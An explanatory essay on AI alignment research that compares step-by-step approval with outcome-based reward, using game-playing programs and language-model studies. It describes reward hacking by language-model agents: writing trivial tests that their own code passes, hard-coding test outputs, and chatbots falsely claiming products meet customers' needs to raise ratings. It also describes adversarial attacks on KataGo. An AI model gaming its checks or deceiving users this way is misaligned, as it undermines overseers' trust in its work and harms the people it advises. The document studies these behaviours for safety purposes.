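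In backgammon, experts made a different kind of mistake. Gerald Tesauro of IBM developed TD-Gammon in the early 1990s and described it in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995). The program learned by playing against itself, with the results as its reward. After an opening roll of 4-1, experts usually left a single piece exposed on a valuable point, hoping to cover it on the next turn. TD-Gammon instead advanced one of its rearmost pieces. When Tesauro had the computer play out both positions many times, the program's move did better on average, and leading players switched to it.

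The backgammon experts knew the risk they were taking, since an opponent hits the exposed piece with 15 of the 36 possible rolls. They misjudged how the good and bad cases would average out over whole games. A large sample of results gives a better estimate of that average than even a careful expert can. Reading ahead along one line would not have settled the question, because there are 21 distinct rolls and often about 20 ways to play each, which makes around 400 possibilities for one turn and 160,000 for two.

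These examples don't show how often experts were wrong. After losing 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo in 2017, the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, said that computers had told humans they were "completely wrong". Beheim's study of 118,348 games between human players, from 1600 to 2024, suggests a smaller upset. He measured how much the mix of first and second moves changed from one period to the next. The rate of change jumped in 2018 but soon fell back to its level before AlphaGo, and moves three to five followed a similar pattern. No new families of openings appeared. The fall shows that players' choices had settled, but not whether they had returned to their old openings. Still, if the programs had refuted most of what experts believed about the first few moves, the change should have been larger and lasted longer. The early 3-3 invasion usually comes after the moves Beheim counted, so his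 measure would largely miss it.

The experts' foresight also depended a lot on past outcomes. Go players had recorded and discussed games for centuries, keeping openings that won and dropping many that lost. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* compares human moves in professional games from the last 300 years with the moves an algorithm similar to AlphaGo Zero would choose. Agreement increased over that period and rose steeply after 2017, when such programs became public.

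Professional Go players have also let one expert's opinion outweigh their own results. Beheim describes a reply in one opening that was popular by the early 1990s and had a respectable win rate. In 1996, Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, singled it out as poor. Whether or not he was right, professionals soon stopped playing it.

### An ending that takes 66 moves to win

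Experts have misjudged chess endings in ways that no realistic amount of lookahead would correct. In the nineteenth century, they concluded that a player with only a king and a knight could draw against a king and two bishops with a particular defence. The computer scientist Ken Thompson examined this ending in the 1980s using a database of every possible position. The side with the bishops wins from nearly all of them, but can need up to 66 moves to capture the knight.

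To build such a database, a computer first marks the positions that are already decided. It then marks those from which a player can move into a winning position and those from which every move loses, and repeats this step until no more positions can be marked. The finished table is a perfect rater for this ending. The method uses the same backward reasoning that proves the theorem on ideal approval, and it works here because five pieces can stand on a chessboard in only about a billion ways.

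A grandmaster who looked 20 moves ahead in one of the longest wins might still think the knight was safe. An explanation would not help much either, because if the defender had just two sensible replies on each of 66 moves, the grandmaster would have about 7 × 10¹⁹ lines to check, unless they noticed which ones led to the same positions. Experts could only trust the endgame table or find some general principle in its moves.

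The true value of these positions also depends on whether the fifty-move rule applies. Under that rule, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. An expert who scored the longest of these wins as a draw could therefore be right in an actual game.

### Learning from results and learning from experts

AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) compared it with a network of the same design trained to predict human experts' moves. The second network predicted those moves better, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it within 24 hours of starting training. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero later won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, the program that had beaten Ke Jie.

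This comparison shows that a system can learn more from results than from imitating experts, but it doesn't test step approval. The experts supplied the moves they would have played, and nobody asked them to score moves they would not have thought of. AlphaGo Zero also used search to improve its own training targets, so its advantage did not come from results alone.

Backgammon offers a closer comparison. Before TD-Gammon, Tesauro and Terrence Sejnowski trained a network on positions and moves that a human expert had evaluated. They reported in *A Parallel Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* (1989) that it reached an intermediate-to-advanced level. TD-Gammon eventually played about as well as the world's best players, but its final version had trained on 1.5 million games, far more than any expert could score by hand. The difference in strength may reflect how few games an expert has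 time to score as much as the limits of an expert's foresight.

People already knew some of what these programs learned from results. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* examined a chess program that had learned from self-play and had never seen a human game. Researchers could recover many human chess concepts from its network's activity. So an expert would have had familiar reasons to approve at least some of what it learned.

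### Experts who have seen the program's moves

Experts can revise their ratings once a stronger player shows them a better continuation. According to *Computers and chess masters*, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of professional Go moves was fairly stable until a free deep-learning program appeared in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by two points in less than two years. Younger players improved much more than older ones.

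If these are points of winning probability, the gain accumulates across moves. By the performance difference lemma, giving up two fewer points on each of ten moves adds up to 20 points.

The programs themselves seem to have caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* also describes a natural experiment by Shin and colleagues, in which players with access to the program improved significantly, while players serving in the South Korean army, who had no access, did not. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues studied more than 5.8 million decisions professionals made between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs arrived, players made better moves and tried new ones more often, and the new moves tended to be better.

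Experts could learn to recognise some good moves they had overlooked or rejected, but they learned this from programs trained on game results. The army players had the same talent and the same centuries of theory, but they did not improve without the programs.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this kind of learning directly in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's network that corresponded to multi-move plans. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of the program could learn it from examples and AlphaZero's games represented it better than human games did. The first test removed 97.6% of the candidates. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve chess positions that illustrated the remaining patterns. Next, they studied AlphaZero's continuations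 for those positions, with no verbal explanation, and tried new positions that illustrated the same patterns.

The four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 positions (25%) before the lesson and 24 of 51 (47%) after it. Each of them improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. They did better on eight of the 13 patterns, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since the sample is tiny and the second set of positions might have been easier. The lesson may also just have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves.

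The researchers selected positions on which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed and counted a solution as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, so the 25% does not estimate how often grandmasters misjudge a position. The grandmasters also had to find the moves themselves, which is harder than scoring a move that has already been played, as a rater does.

Two of the positions show how far ahead a rater might have to look. In the first, a grandmaster put his bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked a knight with the bishop, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated to the same square. The reason appears after eleven half-moves, six by White and five by Black, when White has given up the queen for a knight and a bishop. By the usual piece values, White has traded nine points for six, but White stands better because the pawn's advance has weakened Black's king. Without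 that advance, White would be lost. A rater who looked eleven half-moves ahead and then counted the pieces would still reject the plan.

In the second, AlphaZero's line runs for 12 moves by White, including a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king that the grandmaster called "not natural". After seeing the line, he could give ordinary reasons for its first move, a quiet queen move that stopped an enemy knight and protected a pawn. A rater may therefore approve the first step of a good plan without foreseeing the rest. The agent would still need approval for the strange moves later, but by then the rater would have fewer of them left to foresee.

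### A chess player trained only on ratings

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a strong chess player on ratings of individual moves. Their success counts against the argument that step approval can't teach superhuman planning because it contains no results. They took positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and ignored how the games had ended. Stockfish 16, a top chess program, produced 15.3 billion ratings by spending 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position and estimating the chance of winning after it.

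A neural network learned to predict the ratings. It predicts a rating for every legal move and plays the one with the highest, without looking ahead. It never receives game results, so it is in effect a myopic learner with a very strong rater. In fast games against people on Lichess, it reached an Elo rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. The rating in the table comes from a separate tournament between programs and is not comparable with the Lichess rating.

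| Player | Learned from | Looks ahead while playing | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on Stockfish's ratings | Ratings | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish with 50 ms per move (the rater) | Other programs' evaluations | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| AlphaZero, proposing moves | Self-play | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, judging positions | Self-play | One move | 1992 | 82.0% |
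| AlphaZero with search | Self-play | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, proposing moves | Self-play | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, judging positions | Self-play | One move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero with search | Self-play | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

The network remained weaker than its rater. A gap of 412 points means it would score about 9% against Stockfish, and Ruoss and colleagues think the method is "unlikely to significantly outperform the oracle", meaning the rater. Some of this shortfall comes from the learner. Giving Stockfish ten times as long for each rating made no clear difference to a small network, which solved 84.0% of puzzles with the quick ratings and 83.3% with the slow ones. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of data but a better way of fitting the ratings, and their network solved puzzles as well as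 AlphaZero did with search.

In the same experiment, Ruoss and colleagues also trained one small network on ratings of individual moves and another to copy Stockfish's best move, using the same number of examples for each. The network trained on ratings was 252 Elo points stronger, enough to score about 81% against the other, as we would expect if approval can teach more than demonstrations.

Stockfish had advantages that a human rater lacks. It rates by searching through possible continuations, and the rules of chess give it an exact model of what each move does. Its ratings therefore rely on simulated consequences, even though the learner never sees a result. The experiment shows that step ratings are enough to train a strong player when a strong rater already exists, but it doesn't show how to get such a rater for a task that nobody is yet that good at.

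When it judged the position after each move, the self-taught network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, scored 119 points higher than the ratings-trained one. Ruoss and colleagues warn that the two networks differ in design, data and the information they receive, so the gap can't be attributed to outcome reward. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a newer Leela network that plays at grandmaster level just by proposing moves, so either kind of training can produce strong chess without search.

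The way Ruoss and colleagues prepared the ratings caused one peculiar failure. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports how many moves the mate will take instead of an ordinary score, and they recorded every such result as a 100% chance of winning. A win in three moves was therefore rated the same as a win in five, and the network sometimes switched between plans instead of finishing one. Small chances of a mistake add up as a game gets longer, so the network could draw or even lose from a won position. The researchers fixed this by using Stockfish to choose the move when all of the network's top five moves scored above 99%. Rating slower wins slightly lower might also have helped. An agent on a long task can fail in the same way if a rater approves every step that keeps success possible.

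### Filan's proposed experiment

Ruoss and colleagues used a rater that was stronger than the agent, so their result can't show how far an agent can surpass a weaker rater. Filan proposed training a Go program on the judgements of a 5-dan amateur, which would test this. Another Go program of that strength could supply the ratings instead of human amateurs. Filan and Lindner spoke of the experiment as not yet done. Lindner said that training such systems was no longer very hard, and Filan thought that a graduate student could manage it, perhaps with computing power from volunteers.

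The chess tournament hints at what the first round of training might achieve. AlphaZero's network can propose a move directly, or it can evaluate the position after every legal move and pick the best. It played 215 Elo points stronger when it evaluated positions, and Leela Chess Zero gained 126 points the same way. If a 5-dan amateur gained as much by rating moves instead of proposing them, an agent trained on their ratings would beat them in perhaps two-thirds to three-quarters of games, but it would remain far below the best programs.

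Comparing these networks to a human rater is only an analogy, since both had learned from millions of games and a human's ratings might be less consistent. Looking further ahead through search produced a much larger gain, adding another 478 points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela. So the second part of Filan's proposal, letting the rater play out some moves before scoring, would probably matter more than the first.

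The experiment should also test the agent against unfamiliar opponents. Ruoss and colleagues' network had a Lichess rating of 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. They suggest that people resign lost positions which the network might have failed to win, that programs take more advantage of its occasional tactical errors, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. An agent that had learned to exploit one amateur's style of judgement could likewise look stronger than it is.

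### Where programs trained on results go wrong

Outcome reward also leaves weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a leading Go program that had learned from self-play. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it could no longer be saved. The attacking program was otherwise so weak that human amateurs could beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help.

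An amateur would have seen the danger to the ring of stones several moves earlier and would have given a high score to a defensive move. KataGo is a much stronger player, but it overlooked the danger. The billions of self-play positions it learned from rarely included this one, and results can correct a judgement only in situations that the agent reaches. Human ratings might be most useful in the situations it rarely reaches, even when they come from an amateur who would misjudge move 37.

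### What exact rules leave out

Farquhar and colleagues point out that move 37 was good because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. A program that wins by a method nobody understands has still won. When the reward may be wrong, a high-reward plan that nobody understands could be a discovery or a reward hack, and they argue that people can't reliably tell which. Games therefore show the opportunities that step approval misses, but the harm it is meant to prevent cannot occur in them.

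Go, chess and backgammon make a rater's foresight look better than it would be in fields such as business and medicine. An expert who doubts a move can set up the position and play it out as often as necessary, with little effort. Nobody can rerun a company's first ten years or a patient's treatment from the same starting point. An agent that writes a proposal can also choose the words most likely to win the rater's approval, which is not possible with a chess move.

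In another respect, small weaknesses matter more in games than in most work. An opponent looks for the agent's mistakes, and the result is usually a win or a loss, so a player who is slightly but consistently worse can lose nearly every game. By contrast, a factory that runs at 98% of the best possible efficiency still gets most of the benefit. Gaps of several hundred Elo points in Go or chess may therefore correspond to much smaller losses in tasks where a nearly optimal plan is worth almost as much as the best one.

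## Step approval and outcome reward compared in language models

A chess program can rate nearly any move, but no comparable rater exists for the steps a language model writes as it works through a problem. Developers have mainly scored these steps in two ways. People can read a step and judge it, or a model can finish the task from that step many times while a program counts the successes. Researchers often call both methods process supervision, but only the first can be used to test whether foresight can replace outcomes, because the second still derives each step's reward from outcomes.

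*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies the counting method to mathematics problems with known answers. For each step of a written solution, a model called the completer finishes the solution eight times from that step, and a program checks the final answers. The soft score is the fraction of answers that are correct, and the hard score is 1 if any answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues used hard scores because they were easier to train on. Hard scores are generous, since a step from which the completer succeeds only one time in ten still has about a 57% chance of scoring 1.

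The soft score estimates an action value on the assumption that the completer chooses every later action, so "odd" would still score 2 with a completer that never played "follow-up". Farquhar and colleagues list this method among those that MONA rules out.

### Human labels for school mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues made an early comparison on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with whole-number answers. They measured how often a model's final answer was wrong, and asked people to check solutions with correct answers for faulty reasoning. One problem is to work out how many face masks someone uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model reached the correct answer of 12 using the statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

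The simplest comparison was between two models trained without step approval. The first learned by imitating solutions that people had written. The second started from five worked examples in its prompt, generated 96 solutions to each problem and trained on those with correct final answers. When each model chose its answer by majority vote among 96 attempts, they got similar shares of final answers wrong, 22.3% and 23.5%. But the second model had faulty reasoning behind 19.8% of its correct answers, compared with 11.4% for the first.

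Uesato and colleagues then trained two kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a solution will reach the correct answer. A process reward model learns from human labels to predict whether the steps so far are correct. They used each kind to select among finished answers and to train the language model further. The table shows the results for language models that had first been trained to imitate human solutions.

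| Further training | Answer selected by | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning behind correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| None | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| None | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| RL with outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| RL with process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

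The small differences in the last column mean little, because raters checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The 3.4% in the fourth row would be 0% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 6.8% if it counted when either did.

Most of the improvement in the table comes from selecting among 96 answers. When each model gave a single answer, so that only training made a difference, the imitator was wrong on 41.1% of problems. RL on final answers reduced this to 35.0%, RL with the process reward model to 34.4%, and RL with the outcome reward model to 31.2%. So the human step labels helped train the model, but they did no better than a signal learned from final answers.

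The RL with the process reward model was myopic. At each step, the model proposed 96 continuations and kept the one with the highest score, and it then trained on the steps it had kept. This makes the experiment unusually close to step approval with myopic optimisation. But the scores relied on more than foresight. The human raters saw a correct reference solution and the model's whole attempt before marking its first major mistake. And because only 1,560 attempts had labels, Uesato and colleagues started the process reward model from the reward model they had already trained on outcomes.

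The outcome reward model also learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model could recognise a correct step more easily than it could work out the final answer. They caution that this may depend on the subject, because faulty reasoning in mathematics rarely leads to a correct answer. In such a subject, a model can learn from outcomes much of what it would have learned from a human rater.

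### Better selection on harder problems

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clearer advantage for step labels on MATH, a harder problem set. They used models fine-tuned from GPT-4 and collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, compared with fewer than 10,000 labels in the earlier study. Given up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the process reward model selected a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems, outperforming both majority voting and an outcome reward model.

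The process reward model also did better on recent exam questions in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics. Selecting among 100 solutions to each question, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with smaller models. They used their large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained the small reward models on the same solutions with different labels. The models trained on step labels were again better at selecting solutions than those trained on labels for whole solutions. Credit assignment probably explains the difference, because most attempts at a hard problem fail and only step labels identify where the mistake is.

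All these tests used the scores only to select among answers. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use RL to train the model that wrote the solutions. Scores that work well for selection could therefore still contain errors that an agent trained on them would learn to exploit.

The labels also required less foresight than step approval for a long task would. The labellers knew the correct final answer and mainly had to judge whether each step was valid. They could label a step as neutral if it was valid but made no progress, a judgment that requires some idea of where the solution is going. But the best method of scoring solutions ignored this distinction and counted neutral steps as positive.

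In an early phase of data collection, Lightman and colleagues had labellers choose among possible next steps, or write their own if all of them were bad. The solution then continued from a step the labellers had approved, but it often got stuck in a long series of reasonable statements that brought it hardly any closer to an answer. The researchers later switched to labelling complete solutions that the model had already generated. An agent trained to take valid steps could get stuck in the same way, unless the rater also scores how much each step helps.

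### Outcome reward spread over steps

Reinforcement learning (RL) with the step scores from *Math-Shepherd* improved models more than RL with an outcome reward model, which gives a single score for the whole solution. Without RL, a version of Mistral-7B solved 77.9% of GSM8K problems. RL with the outcome reward model raised this to 81.8%, and RL with step scores instead raised it to 84.1%. On MATH, the corresponding figures were 28.6%, 31.3% and 33.0%. The results for LLaMA2-7B were in the same order on both tests.

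No person judged a step in this experiment, so the gain is not evidence for human foresight. It suggests that outcomes are more useful when an algorithm uses them to credit particular steps. The step-level method also had far more outcomes to learn from. For a five-step solution, eight completions from each step give it 40 results, while an ordinary outcome reward model gets one.

The choice of who completes the solution can matter as well. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) proposes scoring a step by its advantage under a separate policy, called the prover, instead of by its action value under the policy being trained. The score then measures how much the step improves the prover's chance of success. In the full method, the agent's own action value still counts, and training maximises

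Q(agent) + α × A(prover),

where A is the advantage and α sets its weight.

In the two-step task, suppose the agent would play "ordinary" in the second state, so its own action values are 6 for "safe" and 2 for "odd". A prover chooses between "safe" and "odd" with equal probability, but always plays "follow-up" in the second state. It earns 6 after "safe" and 10 after "odd", for an average of 8, so the advantages are −2 and 2. If α is above 1, "odd" gets the higher combined score and the agent tries a step it would otherwise have avoided. With an α of 2, for example, the combined scores are 6 − 4 = 2 for "safe" and 2 + 4 = 6 for "odd".

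*Rewarding Progress* compares this combined reward with the agent's action values alone in a simplified experiment. After 100 rounds of training, the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed grew five times faster with the number of attempts under the combined reward than under action values alone. The experiment used exact action values and advantages, which no developer would have in practice. Still, it supports the idea that a step's score should not always be based on the agent's present ability. A human rater who knows how a better agent would continue could serve as the prover, but so could a stronger model, with a program counting its results.

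### Why DeepSeek set step scores aside

Several *Math-Shepherd* researchers worked at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. A little over a year after that paper, DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it had trained a strong reasoning model without such scores. The 2025 paper also describes an earlier version, R1-Zero. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), R1-Zero learned only from fixed rules that checked whether its answer matched the known one, its code ran correctly and its output had the required format.

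DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the project but dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the company's reasons. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning, and it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also found that a learned model of step quality leads to reward hacking, and that repeatedly retraining the model complicates the process. The company avoided other neural reward models in large-scale reasoning training for the same reason.

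The first two reasons would apply to human raters too. Reward hacking is mainly a concern when a model is trained against a learned copy of someone's judgement, and myopic optimisation would not remove that concern. A checker that compares the final answer with the known one is much harder to exploit.

DeepSeek's experience therefore supports using outcome reward for problems with answers that a program can check. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks, so step scores were not necessary for performance at that level. In the last stage of R1's training, which covered a wider range of tasks, DeepSeek supplemented its rule-based rewards with neural reward models based on people's preferences.

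### When the agent writes its own tests

Mathematics suits outcome reward because a correct answer is a good measure of success. Uesato and colleagues expected step approval and outcome reward to differ more in subjects where bad behaviour can produce a highly rated result. Farquhar and colleagues built such a case in their MONA experiment on test-driven development, in which a language model writes the tests for its own code.

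The task has two steps. The agent, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first reads a description of a simple programming problem and writes ten tests, each with an input and the expected output. A second language model scores the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, with a small penalty for fewer than ten. The agent then writes a program and receives another score from 0 to 1 for the proportion of its own tests that the program passes, with a small penalty for long code.

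These instructions don't reward the agent for writing tests that cover the problem well. If the program has to count items in a list, the agent can write tests whose correct output is always zero. A program that returns zero for every input then passes. David Lindner told Filan that ordinary RL on the task typically produces this kind of solution.

Suppose the rater scores thorough tests 0.95 and trivial ones 0.90, and the agent's programs pass 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary RL adds the pass rate to the rater's score, so it favours trivial tests, which total 1.90 against 1.55 for thorough ones. Myopic optimisation favours thorough tests because it compares only the rater's scores in the first step.

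Farquhar and colleagues trained agents with both methods, using identical scores and ten random seeds for each, then evaluated the agents' programs on high-quality held-out tests. The agents trained with ordinary RL wrote trivial tests and earned more measured reward than the MONA agents, but their programs did worse on the held-out tests. Agents trained with each method tried multi-step hacks during training, so MONA's result was not due to a failure to discover them.

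Gemini could already solve many of the problems, so the prompt described it as a "bad programmer" that should write an incorrect solution, which left room for RL to improve it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt probably affected how the agent explored and learned, so the size of the gap may not carry over to a model that tries to do well from the start.

MONA also does not prevent cheating that happens entirely within the second step. The agent can write a program that lists every test input and returns the expected output for each, without solving the problem. Lindner said this sometimes happened, for some reason more often with ordinary RL, and that the penalty for long code discouraged it.

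### Did the rater prefer good tests?

Filan doubted that myopic optimisation explained why MONA's tests were better. If the rater cared only about correctness, trivial tests would score as well as thorough ones and be shorter and easier to write. In the invented example, both might score 0.95, so myopic optimisation would not favour the thorough tests.

Lindner agreed that in this case the result would depend on what the model was inclined to write before training. He did not expect it to begin with trivial tests, and training would not push it towards them. But he thought the good tests were probably due mainly to the rater, which was told to judge correctness but also seemed to prefer more comprehensive tests. His team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

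This qualification matters because the paper presents the rater as ignoring test coverage. If Lindner is right, the rater supplied some of the missing foresight. He defended this as realistic, since the rater was meant to represent a person who cannot judge the tests perfectly but finds it odd when they all have the same answer. He also pointed out that ordinary RL used the same rater and still learned the hack, so the rater's preferences cannot explain the difference between the methods.

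Lindner's last point is convincing about the comparison. It shows that passing the second reward back to the first step can overwhelm a rater's mild preference for good work, but not that MONA would find good work without that preference. Filan wondered what would happen if the preparations for a real reward hack looked just as good to people as ordinary work, in which case the agent's initial habits would matter a great deal. Lindner again expected such preparations to score lower in most cases. A run that rewarded only correctness would show how much the result depends on the rater's preference.

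The task also compares step approval with a faulty outcome reward. If the held-out tests had determined the outcome reward, trivial tests would not have helped the agent earn it. The experiment is evidence that modest approval can beat an outcome reward the agent can manipulate, but not that approval can match a reliable one.

### Advice that looks good until someone follows it

Raters who predict outcomes can also be easier to manipulate than raters who observe them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, a customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, chooses one of three products or buys nothing. The chatbot can see a table of product features, but the customer has to ask about them. A customer who rates the advice straight after the conversation gives foresight feedback,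 because the rating depends on how they expect the purchase to turn out.

Liang and colleagues compared immediate ratings with ratings given after simulated hindsight. In the hindsight version, after the customer chooses a product, a language model simulates what happens next, including whether the product meets the customer's requirement, before the rating is given. They argue on theoretical grounds that a chatbot can raise an immediate rating by making the customer too optimistic, but that this does not raise a hindsight rating if the simulated outcome does not depend on what the customer believes about the product.

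A language model playing the customer gave the training feedback. As training on immediate ratings continued, the customer's satisfaction rose while the real value of its choices fell below zero. Some chatbots claimed that products met the 8K requirement when none did. Training with simulated hindsight raised both satisfaction and real value.

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people. Participants chatted by selecting questions with prepared answers, decided whether to buy, and rated the service before and after learning whether the product met their requirement. The researchers scored the value of each choice as 0 for no purchase, −1 for an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable option.

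| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On first impression, people could hardly tell the two chatbots apart, although one gave much worse advice. This is strong evidence against relying on foresight when the rater's information comes mostly from the agent, but weaker evidence against foresight in general. A rater with access to the product table could have marked down a false claim about a television's resolution before anyone bought it.

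Farquhar and colleagues respond in the MONA paper that Liang and colleagues address a single-step hack, in which the chatbot misleads the customer within one piece of advice, and that MONA does not claim to prevent such hacks. They argue that hindsight feedback can bring back multi-step hacks, as approval based on a frozen model's decisions did in the loan experiment. For future superhuman systems, they would keep foresight feedback and deal with single-step hacks by other means, such as better tools for human oversight.

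The two experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In the shopping task, the outcome was a good measure of what the customer wanted, and the rater's forecast was poor. In the loan task, the outcome reward was the problem. The choice between foresight and hindsight therefore depends on whether the rater's expectations or the result is easier to corrupt in a given task. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture the consequences of a longer process with many stages, where the concern about multi-step hacks is greatest.

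### Step scores for agents that use tools

When an agent browses websites, edits files or runs experiments, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct. Opening a file may help or waste time, depending on what is in it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that process reward models for such agents therefore have to use eventual outcomes to estimate whether an action was correct, unlike those for mathematics, where a person can check a line of algebra.

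Newer step verifiers for mathematics also draw on outcomes, though less obviously. Some are generative verifiers, language models that write out their reasons before scoring a step. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes one, RL Tango, that learns to judge steps directly from outcome rewards. Another, in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), was trained on step labels from Gemini 3 Pro, which was given the correct final answer. The verifier is also given that answer when it scores a solution, and it is meant for evaluating reasoning rather than training an agent.

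*LeanPRM* trains a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary language, using labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. These labels require neither human foresight nor a final result. But Lean checks whether a step is valid, and a series of valid steps can get no closer to the theorem. There is also no equivalent of Lean for most things an agent does on a computer.

DeepSeek's success with outcome reward on checkable problems does not establish which signal is better for long agent tasks, because those tasks may lack a reliable final check. If step scores worked better but came from counting successes, the result would show the value of better credit assignment rather than a rater's foresight. A direct test would have people score an agent's actions before seeing their results, train one agent on those scores and another on final results, and compare both on a measure that neither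 agent could influence.

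## Raters helped by search, decomposition or AI critics

Scalable oversight methods help people judge work they could not easily judge alone, including raters who score an agent's actions before seeing the results. Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that human experts understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Scalable oversight is meant to widen that area, while MONA removes the agent's incentive to leave it. The two can work together, because an agent trained with MONA can learn more plans if its rater recognises more of them as good.

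### Searching through continuations

A rater with a model of the task can use search to try out a step before scoring it. In the two-step task, the rater would play "odd" in the model, try both actions in the second state, find the payoff of 10 and score "odd" at 10, even if it had not thought of "follow-up" beforehand.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, used search as a teacher in a method called expert iteration. They tested it on Hex, a board game in which players take turns to place stones and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. The expert is a slow search, and the apprentice is a neural network that can choose a move without searching. Training repeats four steps:

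1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position to find the best moves.
3. A new apprentice learns to predict the expert's choices.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's next searches, which makes the expert stronger.

The expert judges a move by simulating games. In the basic version, each simulation follows promising moves until it reaches a new position, then finishes the game with random moves and records who won. Apart from one refinement, the search prefers moves with a high value of

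r/n + c√(log N / n) + wp/(n + 1).

Here n is the number of times the search has tried the move, r is the number of those tries that led to a win, and N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position. The middle term makes the search more likely to pick moves it has rarely tried. In the last term, p is the probability the apprentice gives the move, and the weight w was 100. A move with a p of 0.5 gets a bonus of 50 before its first simulation, but only 0.5 after 99 simulations, so simulated results gradually replace the apprentice's judgement.

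With 10,000 simulations per move, a search guided by an apprentice won 97% of its games against an unguided one. An unguided search given twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against the original. An apprentice playing without search matched the unguided search that had taught it, winning 87 of 162 games. The final search program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both used 10,000 simulations.

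Anthony and colleagues point out that the expert's strength limits the new apprentice in each round. But the limit rises as the expert improves, and later apprentices easily outperformed earlier experts. A competence ceiling can therefore rise during training if the agent's progress also improves its rater.

The search needs a model that predicts what each move does, which in Hex is the rules, and a way to score the positions where it stops. The first scores came from the real results of random games played under the rules. Anthony and colleagues later added a network that estimated a position's value, which they trained on the results of games the apprentice had played.

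Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a similar cycle in AlphaZero. For each position, AlphaZero's network produces a probability p(a) for every move a and an estimate v of the final result. A search uses both and returns improved probabilities π(a). AlphaZero plays a move drawn from these, and continues until the game ends with a result z of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

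(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large network weights. The sum makes the network's move probabilities more like those from the search. On its own, this part resembles myopic optimisation, because the target for each position is the search's judgement of that position and no later reward flows back to the move. The squared term, however, trains the value estimate on the result of the game. The next searches use the new estimate, which changes their judgements and therefore the moves the network learns. Outcomes still teach AlphaZero which moves are good, but they do so through its rater.

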